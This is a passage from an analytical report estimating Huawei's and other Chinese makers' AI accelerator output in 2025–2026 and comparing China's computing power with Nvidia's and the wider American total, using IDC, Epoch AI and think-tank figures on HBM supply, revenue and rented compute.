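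Production and shipments also differ. Cambricon made 127,673 chips of all kinds in 2025 and sold 117,436, about 8 percent fewer than it made. The gap is probably larger for a company that launches a new chip late in the year, as Huawei planned to do in 2026 with the Ascend 950DT.

The Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 is almost certainly too low to cover all Ascends, since IDC estimates that Huawei shipped more than 300,000 in the first half of 2025 alone. Epoch AI suggests that the figure covers only Ascends made entirely within China's supply chain. If so, even 200,000 would be too high, because China produced very little HBM in 2025. The explanation is more plausible if the department counted chips with Chinese logic dies, wherever their memory was made.

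Some of those who publish or promote these estimates have a stake in them. A low count helps the Commerce Department argue that its export controls work. A high count helps Huawei attract customers and helps Nvidia argue that the controls have handed its market to competitors. SemiAnalysis has called for tighter controls on HBM, and its forecast that Huawei's output would collapse without foreign memory supports that position.

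### Cambricon and the other Chinese makers

Huawei made about half of the 1.65 million Chinese cards that IDC counted in 2025. The table gives IDC's figures for the five largest makers. For the first half of 2026, only Huawei's figure is a published unit count. The others are each maker's market share multiplied by a total market of about two million cards.

| Maker | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
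| Huawei | 812,000 | 572,000 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 265,000 | About 140,000 |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | About 100,000 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 116,000 | About 80,000 |
| Hygon | About 80,000 | About 60,000 |

The start-ups MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX shipped roughly 65,000 and 50,000 cards in 2025. In the first half of 2026, nine of the 11 Chinese makers that IDC follows shipped more than they had a year earlier.

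Cambricon's figure is the easiest to check because the company publishes its unit sales. It sold 117,436 chips, including small ones for devices outside data centres. Epoch AI estimates from Cambricon's revenue that about 7,200 were these smaller chips, which leaves about 110,000 of its main accelerator, the Siyuan 590. IDC's figure of 116,000 is only about 5 percent higher. The close match makes IDC's other figures slightly more credible, although IDC may have based this one on Cambricon's own report.

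Unit counts can also be uninformative because they include the small chips. Cambricon's annual report counts a small chip and a Siyuan 590 as one unit each, although the company earned about 471 yuan per small chip and about 58,760 yuan ($8,510) per Siyuan 590.

IDC's total probably mixes strong and weak chips too. Epoch AI puts Huawei's share of China's AI computing production at about 80 percent, but IDC puts its share of cards shipped at only 49 percent. If both are right, the average card from another Chinese maker has only a quarter of the computing power of the average Ascend. The Siyuan 590, one of those other cards, has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 4,500, roughly 40 percent of the average for Ascends made in 2025. Many of the rest must therefore be considerably weaker, as small inference cards would be, so the 1.65 million can't be used as a count of chips that could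 train a large model.

Cambricon has grown quickly, from about 25,000 Siyuan 590s in 2024 to 110,000 in 2025. In 2024 a single customer, widely thought to be TikTok's owner, ByteDance, provided 79 percent of its revenue, but in 2025 four new large buyers entered its top five. Bloomberg reported a target of 500,000 chips for 2026, including up to 300,000 of the Siyuan 590 and its successor, the 690. Cambricon will very likely miss that target. It shipped about 100,000 chips in the first half, so it would have to ship 400,000 in the second. It did not expect to mass-produce the 690 until the second half, and its sales have already disappointed investors as chip supply tightened.

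Analysts still expect it to gain market share. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* names Cambricon and Huawei as the likely biggest winners, and Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, also expects the two to dominate. A larger share doesn't necessarily mean more chips, though. Nvidia's shipments to China fell by 44 percent in the year to the first half of 2026, which would have raised the Chinese makers' share even if their own shipments had stayed the same.

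### The four parts of Epoch AI's estimate for 2026

Epoch AI reaches 1.5 million by asking how many chips each of Huawei's sources of memory can supply:

| Chip | Memory | Units | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Probably a type of LPDDR | 750,000 | A press report of Huawei's plan |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM from the stockpile | 430,000 | Stockpile minus estimated use |
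| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | Forecast of Chinese HBM production |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | Unusual revenue at two distributors |
| Total | | 1.5 million | |

Half of the total is therefore a plan that Huawei may or may not have met. 董 reports that Eric Xu, the company's rotating chairman, told a press session in September 2026 that the supply of 950PRs available to the market was "not very large". Xu gave no number. His description could fit 750,000 chips if demand is several times higher, but it does not sound as if production is ahead of plan.

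The 910C figure is consistent with *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026), which reported in August that customers could no longer get the chip. We would expect this if the foreign memory was running out, but the shortage doesn't show how many chips Huawei had made by then.

The smuggling estimate has the weakest method, and it affects more chips than the 80,000 in the table. Another 150,000 chips, all 910Cs, depend indirectly on memory smuggled in 2025, which brings the number affected to 230,000, or 15 percent of the total.

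Later evidence casts the most doubt on the 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM in Epoch AI's estimate. In late November, Chinese memory makers reportedly still weren't producing HBM in volume. Xu said in September that large systems built from the 950DT were still being tested. But Huawei also said that month that it was deploying and testing a cluster of 256,000 cards. If those are 950DTs, the cluster would need 80 percent of all the 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate. Huawei did not say how many were already in place.

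If the smuggled memory didn't exist and Huawei got only half of the expected Chinese HBM, the total would be 750,000 + 280,000 + 120,000, or 1.15 million. This rough lower case still assumes that Huawei met its plan for the 950PR.

The best check on these estimates is IDC's count of 572,000 Huawei cards for the first half of 2026. Nearly all of them must have been 950PRs and older chips, because the 950DT was not due until late in the year. The count is 48 percent of the 1.18 million 950PRs and 910Cs that Epoch AI expects for the full year, so Huawei seems to have been on schedule with these two chips, though the count provides no evidence about the 950DT.

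To reach 1.5 million, Huawei would have to ship 928,000 cards in the second half, 62 percent more than in the first. That is possible, since its shipments rose by up to 70 percent between the two halves of 2025, and the same increase in 2026 would bring the year's total to about 1.55 million. If shipments in the second half only equalled those in the first, the total would be 1.14 million, close to the lower case above. A range of 1.1 to 1.5 million therefore seems reasonable for 2026, with Epoch AI's estimate at the top.

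### What Huawei has said about sales and supply

According to Xu, Huawei's own data indicate that Ascend has already overtaken Nvidia in China. 虎嗅网's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026) notes that Huawei did not publish the market shares or how it calculated them. IDC still puts Nvidia ahead in the first half of 2026, with 678,000 cards to Ascend's 572,000.

IDC and Huawei could both be right if they count different chips. IDC doesn't specify which products make up Nvidia's share, or whether it includes advanced chips such as the B200 and B300, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). Huawei may not be able to count some of the Nvidia chips that IDC includes, and Xu admitted that Nvidia's share is hard to measure. Huawei could also have overtaken Nvidia after June.

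Huawei's statements about short supply are easier to believe. Xu said that Ascend production is far from meeting demand in China, asked suppliers to work faster and make more, and ruled out a full expansion abroad for now. 董 reports that Huawei ships as many chips as it can produce. Xu does not expect supply to meet demand worldwide until around 2029, and perhaps later in China. Another Huawei executive, Yu Chengdong, said that China's advanced chip factories cannot make enough chips for both phones and AI.

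Liao Heng, chief scientist at Huawei's chip-design arm HiSilicon, expects six or seven Chinese laboratories to train frontier models over the next two years, with clusters of about 200,000 chips. If each laboratory wanted one such cluster, together they would need 1.2 to 1.4 million chips, or most of what Huawei can make in a year. They would also have to compete with every company that wants chips for inference.

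In this position, Huawei has little reason to stockpile finished chips, so its shipments should be close to its production, except for chips it has just made or is still testing.

### Checking the count against revenue

Press reports put Huawei's 2026 Ascend revenue at about $12 billion. Dividing that by 1.5 million chips gives $8,000 per chip, much less than the $20,000 Epoch AI assumes for a 950DT.

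Much of this difference arises because only 320,000 of the 1.5 million chips are 950DTs, and the 950PR is much cheaper. 虎嗅网, citing Reuters, reports that the 950PR's price rose from about 60,000 yuan ($8,700) at the start of 2026 to more than 80,000 yuan ($11,600) in the autumn, converted at 6.9 yuan to the dollar.

But cheaper 950PRs don't solve the whole problem:

- 750,000 950PRs at the lower price of $8,700 would bring in $6.5 billion.
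- This leaves $5.5 billion for the other 750,000 chips, or about $7,300 each.

The other chips, the 910C and the 950DT, contain scarce HBM, so Huawei is unlikely to sell them for less than the 950PR. An average of $8,000 also looks low compared with the $8,510 that Cambricon earned in 2025 for a chip with about half the 8-bit speed of an Ascend 950. So either the revenue figure is incomplete or Huawei is selling fewer than 1.5 million chips in 2026.

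The most likely explanation is that Epoch AI counts chips when Huawei makes them, while Huawei records revenue only after a sale. Huawei's first 950DT cluster began operating in November, and customers may not pay for most of the 950DTs until 2027. If none of them count towards 2026 revenue, the remaining $5.5 billion would come from 430,000 910Cs, at about $13,000 each. That price is plausible for a chip with HBM and would be consistent with all of Epoch AI's unit numbers.

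Huawei could also have made fewer chips. In the lower scenario of 1.15 million, average revenue per chip rises to about $10,400. Most of the reduction in that scenario is in 950DTs, so a delay to the 950DT would explain both the lower count and lower revenue.

Discounts probably explain some of the difference too, since large customers often pay less than the quoted price. Cambricon's average price in 2025 was 58,760 yuan, below the market price of 60,000 to 80,000 yuan reported that September. Quotes can also include tax or a dealer's margin, which Huawei doesn't receive. Huawei runs its own cloud service, so it may install some Ascends there without recording a chip sale.

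Finally, $20,000 may be too high a price for the 950DT, especially for the 96-gigabyte version that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. However, 虎嗅网 reports that quotes for the 950DT rose by 20 to 50 percent in two months, so a very low price is unlikely. The revenue figure is too uncertain to disprove the production estimate of 1.5 million chips, but it is a reason to doubt that Huawei will sell that many within the year.

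### How the forecasts from 2025 turned out

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that without more foreign HBM, Huawei would be unable to make one million Ascends in 2026, and that its production would fall from 805,000 in 2025. They expected Chinese memory to be enough for at most 300,000. Huawei shipped nearly twice that number in the first six months of 2026.

The forecast assumed that no more HBM would be smuggled into China, but smuggling explains only a small part of the error. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025, but the company seems to have had enough left for several hundred thousand more 910Cs. They also left out chips with slower memory, such as the 950PR, which makes up half of Epoch AI's total for 2026.

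Patel and colleagues greatly underestimated the number of accelerators but were close on the number that Huawei could equip with Chinese HBM, though the reports from November suggest that the real number with Chinese HBM may be below even Epoch AI's 240,000.

Bloomberg reported a different plan, in which Huawei would make about 300,000 910Cs in 2025 and twice as many in 2026. Huawei probably made twice the planned number in 2025, since Epoch AI estimates that it produced about 600,000. Production then appears to have fallen in 2026 instead of doubling, as Huawei used up its foreign memory and moved to the 950.

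## The gap in total computing power produced each year

Aggregate output is the computing power of all the accelerators that a company or country makes in a year:

aggregate output = number of accelerators × average performance per accelerator

McGuire considers this the best single measure of a country's ability to make AI hardware, since a data centre can, within limits, combine many weak chips to reach the speed of a few strong ones. Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 work out as follows:

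| | Huawei | Nvidia | Nvidia ÷ Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 3.9 |
| H100-equivalents per accelerator | 0.59 | 3.9 | 6.6 |
| Output in H100-equivalents | 0.88 million | 23 million | 26 |

Nvidia makes 3.9 times as many chips as Huawei, and they are 6.6 times as fast on average, so it produces about 26 times as much computing power. It is a coincidence that 6.6 is close to 6.75, the ratio between the B300 and the Ascend 950. The 6.75 is based on the FP4 speeds of those two chips, while the 6.6 is based on the 8-bit speeds of all the chips the two companies make, including older Ascends and new Rubins.

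Huawei's 0.88 million H100-equivalents come from three chips: the 950PR (about 0.38 million), the 910C (0.34 million) and the 950DT (0.16 million). The 910Cs and some of the 950DTs use foreign memory, and the chips that use it supply 43 percent of the total. Huawei will lose most of that share when the stockpile runs out, and will have to replace it before its output can grow.

### More chips or better chips

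If Huawei made as many accelerators as Nvidia (5.9 million) with its present designs, its chips would be as many years behind as they are now, but its output would rise to 3.5 million H100-equivalents, or 15 percent of Nvidia's.

If Huawei made the same 1.5 million accelerators but each was as fast as Nvidia's average chip, its output would rise to 5.9 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia would still produce nearly four times as much.

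On these numbers, better chips would help Huawei more than additional ones, but the calculation treats quality and quantity as independent, when both depend on the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A B300 carries 288 gigabytes of HBM. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use about 86 million gigabytes in 2026, which is enough for about 300,000 B300s. Even with Nvidia's design, Huawei could not build 1.5 million of them.

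### The gap in years

Huawei is about three years behind Nvidia in annual output. Epoch AI's quarterly sales estimates show Nvidia selling about 0.27 million H100-equivalents in 2022, 1.1 million in 2023 and 3.3 million in 2024. Nvidia sold 0.88 million in the twelve months to early November 2023, and Huawei will reach that figure in the twelve months to December 2026.

The lag in total output is shorter than the per-chip lag, which is about four years by Epoch AI's reckoning and nearly five for the Ascend 950 by total processing performance (TPP). Huawei's gap with Nvidia is larger in output (26-fold) than in chip speed (sevenfold), but Nvidia's output also grew faster, by about 2.9-fold a year between late 2023 and 2026, compared with about 1.7-fold a year for the speed of its best chip. The lag in years is L = ln R ÷ ln g, where R is the size of the gap and g is the annual growth factor,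 so faster growth means a shorter lag for a given gap.

Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 was new, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

The table repeats the exercise for other years. The forecasts for 2028 and 2030 are Epoch AI's, and the sections below explain them.

| Huawei's year | Output (millions of H100-equivalents) | Nvidia last made this little in the year to | Lag |
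|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0.53 | July 2023 | 2.4 years |
| 2026 | 0.88 | November 2023 | 3.1 years |
| 2028, using only Chinese HBM | About 1 | December 2023 | 5 years |
| 2030, most optimistic memory case | 12–18 | Spring to autumn 2026 | Over 4 years |

Huawei's output grew by two-thirds from 2025 to 2026, but its lag behind Nvidia lengthened by about eight months because Nvidia had made the same increase in a little over three months of 2023.

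Huawei will therefore make 23 million H100-equivalents in 2029 only if it stays three years behind Nvidia. To do that, it would have to repeat Nvidia's growth, making about 2.9 million in 2027 and nearly 8 million in 2028. Nvidia could grow that fast because TSMC already had large advanced factories and AI companies outbid phone makers for space in them, as described in *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Huawei can likewise take capacity from phone chips at SMIC, but that wouldn't increase its supply of HBM.

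### The Council on Foreign Relations' forecast to 2027

McGuire's forecast for the Council on Foreign Relations, published in December 2025, starts from the number of chips and doesn't model memory. It has a median case and a high case for Huawei:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| Huawei, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
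| Nvidia | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.1 million |
| Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's, high case | 5% | 4% | 2% |

In both cases, Huawei makes only 910Cs in 2025, half 910Cs and half 950s in 2026, and only 950s in 2027. Every year Nvidia releases a new chip, which makes up 20 percent of its production in the first year and 80 percent in the second. In the median case, Huawei's share falls to 1 percent by 2027.

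In the high case, Huawei's share falls from 5 percent in 2025 to 2 percent in 2027, even though it makes five times as many chips. Its computing power grows only 3.2-fold because the 950 has a lower TPP than the 910C. For Huawei's share to fall this far, Nvidia's computing power has to grow about eightfold. Making more chips accounts for a little over a twofold increase, and making faster ones accounts for the rest.

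McGuire also tests a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 and finds that Huawei would still make less than half as much computing power as Nvidia. In the high case, production would rise from 800,000 chips to 80 million. If four million chips provide 2 percent of Nvidia's total computing power, 80 million provide 40 percent.

A year later, some of these assumptions look too pessimistic about Huawei. McGuire thought 800,000 chips in 2025 was twice the highest public estimate, but IDC and Epoch AI now think Huawei made about that many. Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million for 2026 is halfway between the two cases. Nvidia's and Huawei's schedules have also shifted in Huawei's favour. If all four million of Huawei's chips in 2027 were 960s, its share would double to 4 percent, and the delay to Nvidia's Rubin Ultra would raise it a little more. Huawei's share would then stay roughly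 level with 2026 instead of halving.

The forecast has been right about the direction so far. Epoch AI puts Huawei's output at 0.18 million H100-equivalents in 2024 and 0.53 million in 2025. Nvidia sold about 8.5 million in 2025, if its October pace lasted for the rest of the year. That put Huawei's share at about 6 percent in 2025, and it is under 4 percent in 2026.

McGuire applies the same test to Huawei's large systems. Even in the high case, Huawei would have enough chips by 2027 for fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix 384s and about 600 Atlas 950 SuperPoDs, while Nvidia could fill almost 300,000 racks. These counts understate Huawei's output somewhat, because one CloudMatrix is 1.67 times as fast as a GB200 rack and a full SuperPoD is about six times as fast as a Rubin rack. Converted at those rates, Huawei's systems would equal about 12,000 Nvidia racks of mixed generations, or about 4 percent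 of Nvidia's total.

### Output with Chinese memory only

Epoch AI's model estimates how much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) each company can get, converts that into a number of chips, and adds up the chips' speeds. For Nvidia, it assumes that the company uses 52 percent of the world's HBM production in 2026 and 44 percent in 2027 and 2028. For Huawei, it counts only HBM from CXMT and XMC, leaving out stockpiled and smuggled HBM.

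On this basis, Huawei's output stays around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. It rises to about one million H100-equivalents by then, but Nvidia's rises to nearly a hundred million.

Huawei's 240,000 Ascend 950DTs with Chinese HBM in 2026 amount to 120,000 H100-equivalents, or half a percent of Nvidia's output. That share doubles to around 1 percent in two years.

The case is also narrower than "made in China" suggests, because it leaves out the 950PR, which doesn't seem to use HBM. If that chip's memory is also Chinese, which Epoch AI thinks is possible, Huawei would make about half a million H100-equivalents from Chinese parts in 2026, or 2.2 percent of Nvidia's output. The lower figure applies to chips suited to training and decode, and the higher one to all the computing power Huawei could produce without foreign memory.

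Epoch AI splits the gap in the HBM-only case into two factors, the usable memory each company has and the computing power it pairs with each gigabyte:

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73× | 11× |
| Computing power per gigabyte | 2.7× | 9× |
| Total computing power | About 200× | About 100× |

If Huawei had as much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Nvidia in 2026, the gap in total computing power would shrink from 200-fold to 2.7-fold. Matching Nvidia's HBM in 2028 would still leave a ninefold gap. Memory is by far the main constraint now, but by 2028 it is only half of the problem, and the limits on SMIC's process matter about as much. A US policy that limits Chinese memory therefore has most of its effect in the next two years.

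The second row also shows why Huawei gains so little from its new memory. The memory cuts Huawei's disadvantage in HBM by more than a factor of six but only halves its disadvantage in total computing power.

Nvidia is responsible for much of this. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell mainly Rubin Ultra in 2028, which will be slightly faster than Rubin and perhaps have less memory. Huawei's design choices also contribute. The 96-gigabyte 950DT has about 10 TFLOPS in FP8 for each gigabyte of memory, and the 288-gigabyte 960DT will have 7. Huawei is using more memory, its scarcest part, relative to computing speed, which suits decode but lowers the number of operations it gets from each memory stack.

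The 2028 figures depend a lot on Rubin Ultra, whose specifications are not settled. Early reports gave it a terabyte of memory, and more recent ones mention versions with as little as 192 gigabytes. Epoch AI assumes 256 gigabytes and a speed of 38 PFLOPS in FP4, but thinks the speed could be anywhere from Rubin's 35 to double that. If Nvidia put much more memory on each chip, its advantage per gigabyte would be smaller, and the same HBM would make fewer chips. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, the total gap in this case is more than twentyfold.

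### How far the 26-fold figure could move

The HBM-only case describes what China could sustain. The 26-fold gap for 2026 includes all of Huawei's sources of memory, and different assumptions would change it as follows:

| Assumption | Huawei (millions) | Nvidia (millions) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate | 0.88 | 23 | 26 |
| Rubin sells as fast as Blackwell did at first | 0.88 | 19.5 | 22 |
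| Nvidia sells no Rubin chips in 2026 | 0.88 | 14.9 | 17 |
| Huawei makes 1.15 million chips | 0.66 | 23 | 35 |
| Memory bandwidth replaces arithmetic speed | 1.15 | About 20 | 18 |

Rubin raises Nvidia's average a lot because, in an 8-bit count, each one is worth about 8.8 H100s, compared with 2.5 for a B300. For Nvidia's average chip to be worth 3.9 H100s, more than a fifth of the 5.9 million chips, or about 1.3 million, must be Rubins. But according to Epoch AI, Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of its fiscal quarter in July. Nvidia sold about 720,000 Blackwell chips in that generation's first two quarters. If it sells as many Rubins by the end of December, its output will be equivalent to 19.5 million H100s and the gap will be 22-fold.

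However, Nvidia's output would reach about 21 million if it grew 2.5-fold a year, as the whole industry's has since 2024. So 23 million is probably a little high, but not by enough to change the overall conclusion.

In the lower scenario for Huawei, with less Chinese HBM and no smuggling, it produces 1.15 million chips and the gap widens to 35-fold. Poor utilisation alone would widen the gap by the same amount if it slowed all of Huawei's chips by a quarter, as DeepSeek's measurement suggests it does for the 910C.

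Epoch AI's confidence intervals put Huawei's output at no more than 6 percent of Nvidia's in 2026. That limit deserves some scepticism, because Epoch AI warns readers not to take its earlier intervals for Huawei's unit counts too literally. But the estimate would have to be far too low for Huawei to reach even a tenth of Nvidia's 23 million. With its present mix, Huawei would have to make 3.9 million chips to do so, 2.6 times the estimate.

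### Output in memory bandwidth

The last row of the table is a better measure for decode because it counts each chip by its bandwidth relative to the H100's. By this measure, Huawei makes the equivalent of 1.15 million H100s in 2026, and the gap is 18-fold.

Epoch AI calculates total memory bandwidth for the case in which Huawei uses only Chinese HBM. Huawei's total is 1.4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 3.2 percent in 2028, about three times its share of arithmetic. In 2026 Huawei's chips have slightly more bandwidth per gigabyte than Nvidia's, so the whole 71-fold gap comes from the quantity of memory. By 2028 Nvidia's faster memory gives it 2.9 times as much bandwidth per gigabyte, but the total gap still narrows to 32-fold.

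Of the fair measures, this one favours Huawei most, and the trend is also in Huawei's favour. If most of the demand for computing shifts to answering queries, China will still be far behind the United States, but by less than a count of H100-equivalents implies.

### Smuggling and the optimistic case for 2030

Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese makers can supply to it, its output would rise from one million to about 11 million H100-equivalents, or 11 percent of Nvidia's. Huawei would then have about as much HBM as Nvidia, so the remaining ninefold gap would come entirely from the chips.

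This result also assumes that SMIC could supply all the logic dies. At the yields used earlier for the Ascend 960, making 11 million of them would take about 88,000 wafers a month, more than SMIC's entire advanced capacity at the end of 2027. So 11 percent is an upper limit even if China had unlimited money for smuggling.

In Epoch AI's most optimistic memory case, China's HBM wafer starts grow 18-fold by the end of 2030 and Huawei makes only the Ascend 980. That chip has no published memory or speed figures, so Epoch AI assumes 384 gigabytes of memory and 16 PFLOPS in FP4. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, or 12 to 18 percent of Nvidia's 2028 output.

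The comparison favors Huawei because it assumes that Nvidia's output stays flat from 2028 to 2030. If Nvidia's output doubled each year instead, it would reach about 400 million in 2030, and Huawei's share would be 3 to 4.5 percent, roughly the same as in 2026.

### All makers on both sides

Epoch AI's estimates for January to September 2025 allow a comparison that goes beyond Nvidia and Huawei:

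| Maker | H100-equivalents, January–September 2025 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | 5.97 million |
| Google | 1.86 million |
| Amazon | About 0.52 million |
| AMD | 0.47 million |
| Four American makers | 8.8 million |
| Huawei | 0.40 million |
| Other Chinese makers | 0.10–0.16 million |

The figure for Amazon includes a correction Epoch AI made in March 2026, when it cut its estimate of Amazon's deployed Trainium2 chips from 2.5 million to 1.4 million after Amazon published a number.

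The range for the other Chinese makers comes from two methods. If Huawei makes 80 percent of China's computing power, as Epoch AI estimates, the others made the equivalent of about 0.10 million H100s. If every other Chinese card that IDC counted were as fast as Cambricon's main accelerator, which Epoch AI rates at 0.26 of an H100, they made the equivalent of about 0.16 million. Many of those cards are probably much weaker, so the second figure is close to a maximum.

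In these nine months, Nvidia produced 15 times as much computing power as Huawei, and the four American makers together produced 16 to 18 times as much as all the Chinese makers. Counting every maker therefore widens the American lead, as McGuire said, but only slightly, because both countries have sizeable second-tier makers. McGuire's rough estimate that Google produces 34 percent as much computing power as Nvidia is close to the 31 percent in the table.

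Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that shipments of Google's accelerators doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to two million H100-equivalents. Google received more than twice as much computing power in the third quarter as Huawei will produce in all of 2026.

For all of 2026, CNAS cites forecasts of three million Google chips, equivalent to about seven million H100s. Nvidia and Google together would then produce about 30 million H100-equivalents. If Huawei still accounts for 80 percent of Chinese output, China would produce 1.1 million, a 27-fold gap not counting AMD and Amazon. Cambricon could not narrow the gap much, since even its unlikely target of 500,000 chips would add only 0.13 million H100-equivalents if they were all its current model.

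These totals are less exact than the comparison between Nvidia and Huawei. The chips differ in memory and software, so Epoch AI calls conversions between makers approximate and most accurate for training. The table also leaves out Meta, Microsoft, Intel and several start-ups, nearly all of them American. Epoch AI thinks their chips account for less than 10 percent of the world's AI computing power.

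### The case for faster Chinese growth

China is several years behind the United States in both current chips and output. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that China is "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking, but he was trying to win permission to sell there. There is a more serious case for expecting China to catch up.

China has built industries at home before, including solar panels and electric cars, often after foreigners had dismissed its chances. McGuire agrees in an interview, ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, that China is very good at this. Huawei also designed the Ascend 910, which TSMC made and which was on paper the most powerful AI chip in the world in 2019.

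Forecasts of Huawei's production have repeatedly been too low, including McGuire's for 2025. The evidence also doesn't fit McGuire's claim that Chinese output grows only linearly while demand grows exponentially. Huawei's output nearly tripled in 2025, and in McGuire's own scenarios the number of Huawei chips doubles in 2027.

Shortages of manufacturing capacity and memory limit American growth too. CNAS reports that TSMC has been running its 3 nm lines at or above full capacity since late 2025, and that a new factory takes two to four years to build. TSMC and the main memory makers spent less on expansion in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, so they entered the boom with too little capacity. The chief executive of SK Hynix thinks the memory shortage could last until 2030. If Nvidia can't get more wafers and memory, Huawei has time to catch up.

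How much time depends on the two growth rates. If Huawei's output grows h-fold a year and Nvidia's n-fold, Huawei closes a gap of R in

T = ln R ÷ ln (h ÷ n)

years. Epoch AI's forecast for Nvidia, from 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to nearly 100 million in 2028, is growth of about 2.1-fold a year. The table starts from the 26-fold gap and adds a case in which shortages hold Nvidia to 1.5-fold:

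| Huawei's growth per year | Nvidia grows 1.5-fold | Nvidia grows 2.1-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold, as in 2026 | 26 years | Never |
| 2-fold | 11 years | Never |
| 3-fold | 5 years | 9 years |
| 4-fold | 3 years | 5 years |

Huawei plans to double the speed of its chips with each generation, so it would need to make 50 percent more chips a year to triple the total computing power it produces annually. But most of the extra speed has to come from more silicon, so a chip that is twice as fast uses about twice as much of SMIC's wafer supply. Tripling total computing power would therefore take about three times as many wafers. Nvidia gets part of its speed from denser transistors, so its total computing power can grow faster than its wafer supply. In the long run, Huawei's can grow only about as fast as its suppliers' production of good dies and memory.

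McGuire argues that China could buy or copy the machines it needed to make solar panels and cars, but the lithography machines it lacks for AI chips are among the most complicated ever made. Jordan Schneider, who interviewed him for ChinaTalk, adds that Western companies were weak or uninterested in many of the industries that China took over. In AI chips, China has to overtake the best-funded supply chain in the world while that chain is expanding.

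In the same interview, McGuire estimated that Huawei would need to make about 200 million chips to match Nvidia in 2027. He assumed that Nvidia's best chip would be 26 times as fast as Huawei's, which now looks too high. Rubin is 8.75 times as fast as the Ascend 960DT, so if Nvidia makes the same 7 to 8 million chips, Huawei would need about 66 million and would have to raise its production 44-fold in one year.

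## The computing power Chinese developers can actually use

Chinese developers have much more computing power than Huawei's yearly output would give them. They still run chips bought in earlier years, they import or smuggle new ones, and they rent capacity in other countries. Installed compute is the computing power in a country's working data centres at a given date, whoever made the chips. Accessible compute also takes account of renting:

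accessible compute = installed at home + rented abroad − home capacity rented to foreigners

A study by Pilz and Khan for the Institute for Progress, published in December 2026, projects both quantities for the end of the year. It gives them in B300-equivalents, with intervals that should contain the true value 80 percent of the time. The table compares its central estimates with the production gap.

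| What is compared | American lead over China |
|---|---|
| Computing power made in 2026 | About 27 to 1 |
| Installed compute, by where the chips are | About 11 to 1 |
| Accessible compute, by the user's country | 8.1 to 1 |
| Five largest developers on each side | 10 to 1 |
| The same developers, by memory bandwidth | 6.2 to 1 |

The production gap is about the same size in B300-equivalents. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites an estimate of 6.89 million B300-equivalents for American production in 2026 and 62,000 to 160,000 for Huawei's. The Huawei range now looks too low, because Epoch AI's figure of 0.88 million H100-equivalents comes to about 260,000 B300-equivalents. By that figure, American production is about 27 times Huawei's.

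### Why the gap shrinks from 27 to 8

The American production figure includes every chip that American companies design, but many of those chips go to other countries. If America installs 70 percent of them, it adds 19 units of computing power for every unit China makes, rather than 27. If China also got 0.7 units from abroad for every unit it makes, the ratio would fall to 11. Those 0.7 units are less than 3 percent of what American companies produce, so imports too small to matter to Nvidia's sales can change China's position a great deal.

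Installed compute also includes chips bought over several years, and in some of those years China could legally buy better chips than it can now.

Renting explains why the ratio falls from 11 to 8.1. If the American total is the same in both counts, rented capacity adds about 36 percent to what Chinese developers have at home (11 ÷ 8.1 = 1.36) and makes up about 26 percent of the total they can use. In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, King (2026) calculated in May that even a modest share of American cloud capacity could be adding more than 60 percent to China's AI computing power. The two results are compatible if American developers also use a lot of capacity abroad. If the American total were 18 percent larger than the capacity located in the United States, a ratio of 8.1 would mean that renting adds 60 percent to what Chinese developers have at home.

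The gap in computing power between China's five largest developers and America's five largest is wider than the gap between the two countries, so China's computing power must be spread over more companies than America's. The five largest developers' share of the national total is about a fifth smaller in China than in the United States.

The gap in memory bandwidth between the same companies is only 6.2 to 1. Chinese developers have about 1.6 times as much bandwidth per unit of arithmetic speed as American developers, so they are less far behind in decode than in training. This is partly because of the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed to stay under the American performance limits.

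### How other estimates compare

Other recent figures are close to these. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage at about 9 to 1, and Dan Wang, in an essay in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts it at roughly 7 to 1. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2 December 2026), an analysis of American technology controls, projects a sixfold to sevenfold gap in 2027 if the controls are not tightened. It compares all the computing power installed in the United States with all that is available to Chinese firms. The figures differ partly because they count different things. Wang refers only to "compute capacity", which could mean either installed or accessible compute.

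Parrack also estimates that one leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart. This is hard to reconcile with the 10-to-1 ratio between the top five unless the Chinese company is much larger than its peers, which it may well be. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) finds that a single tenant leases a fifth of China's data-centre capacity.

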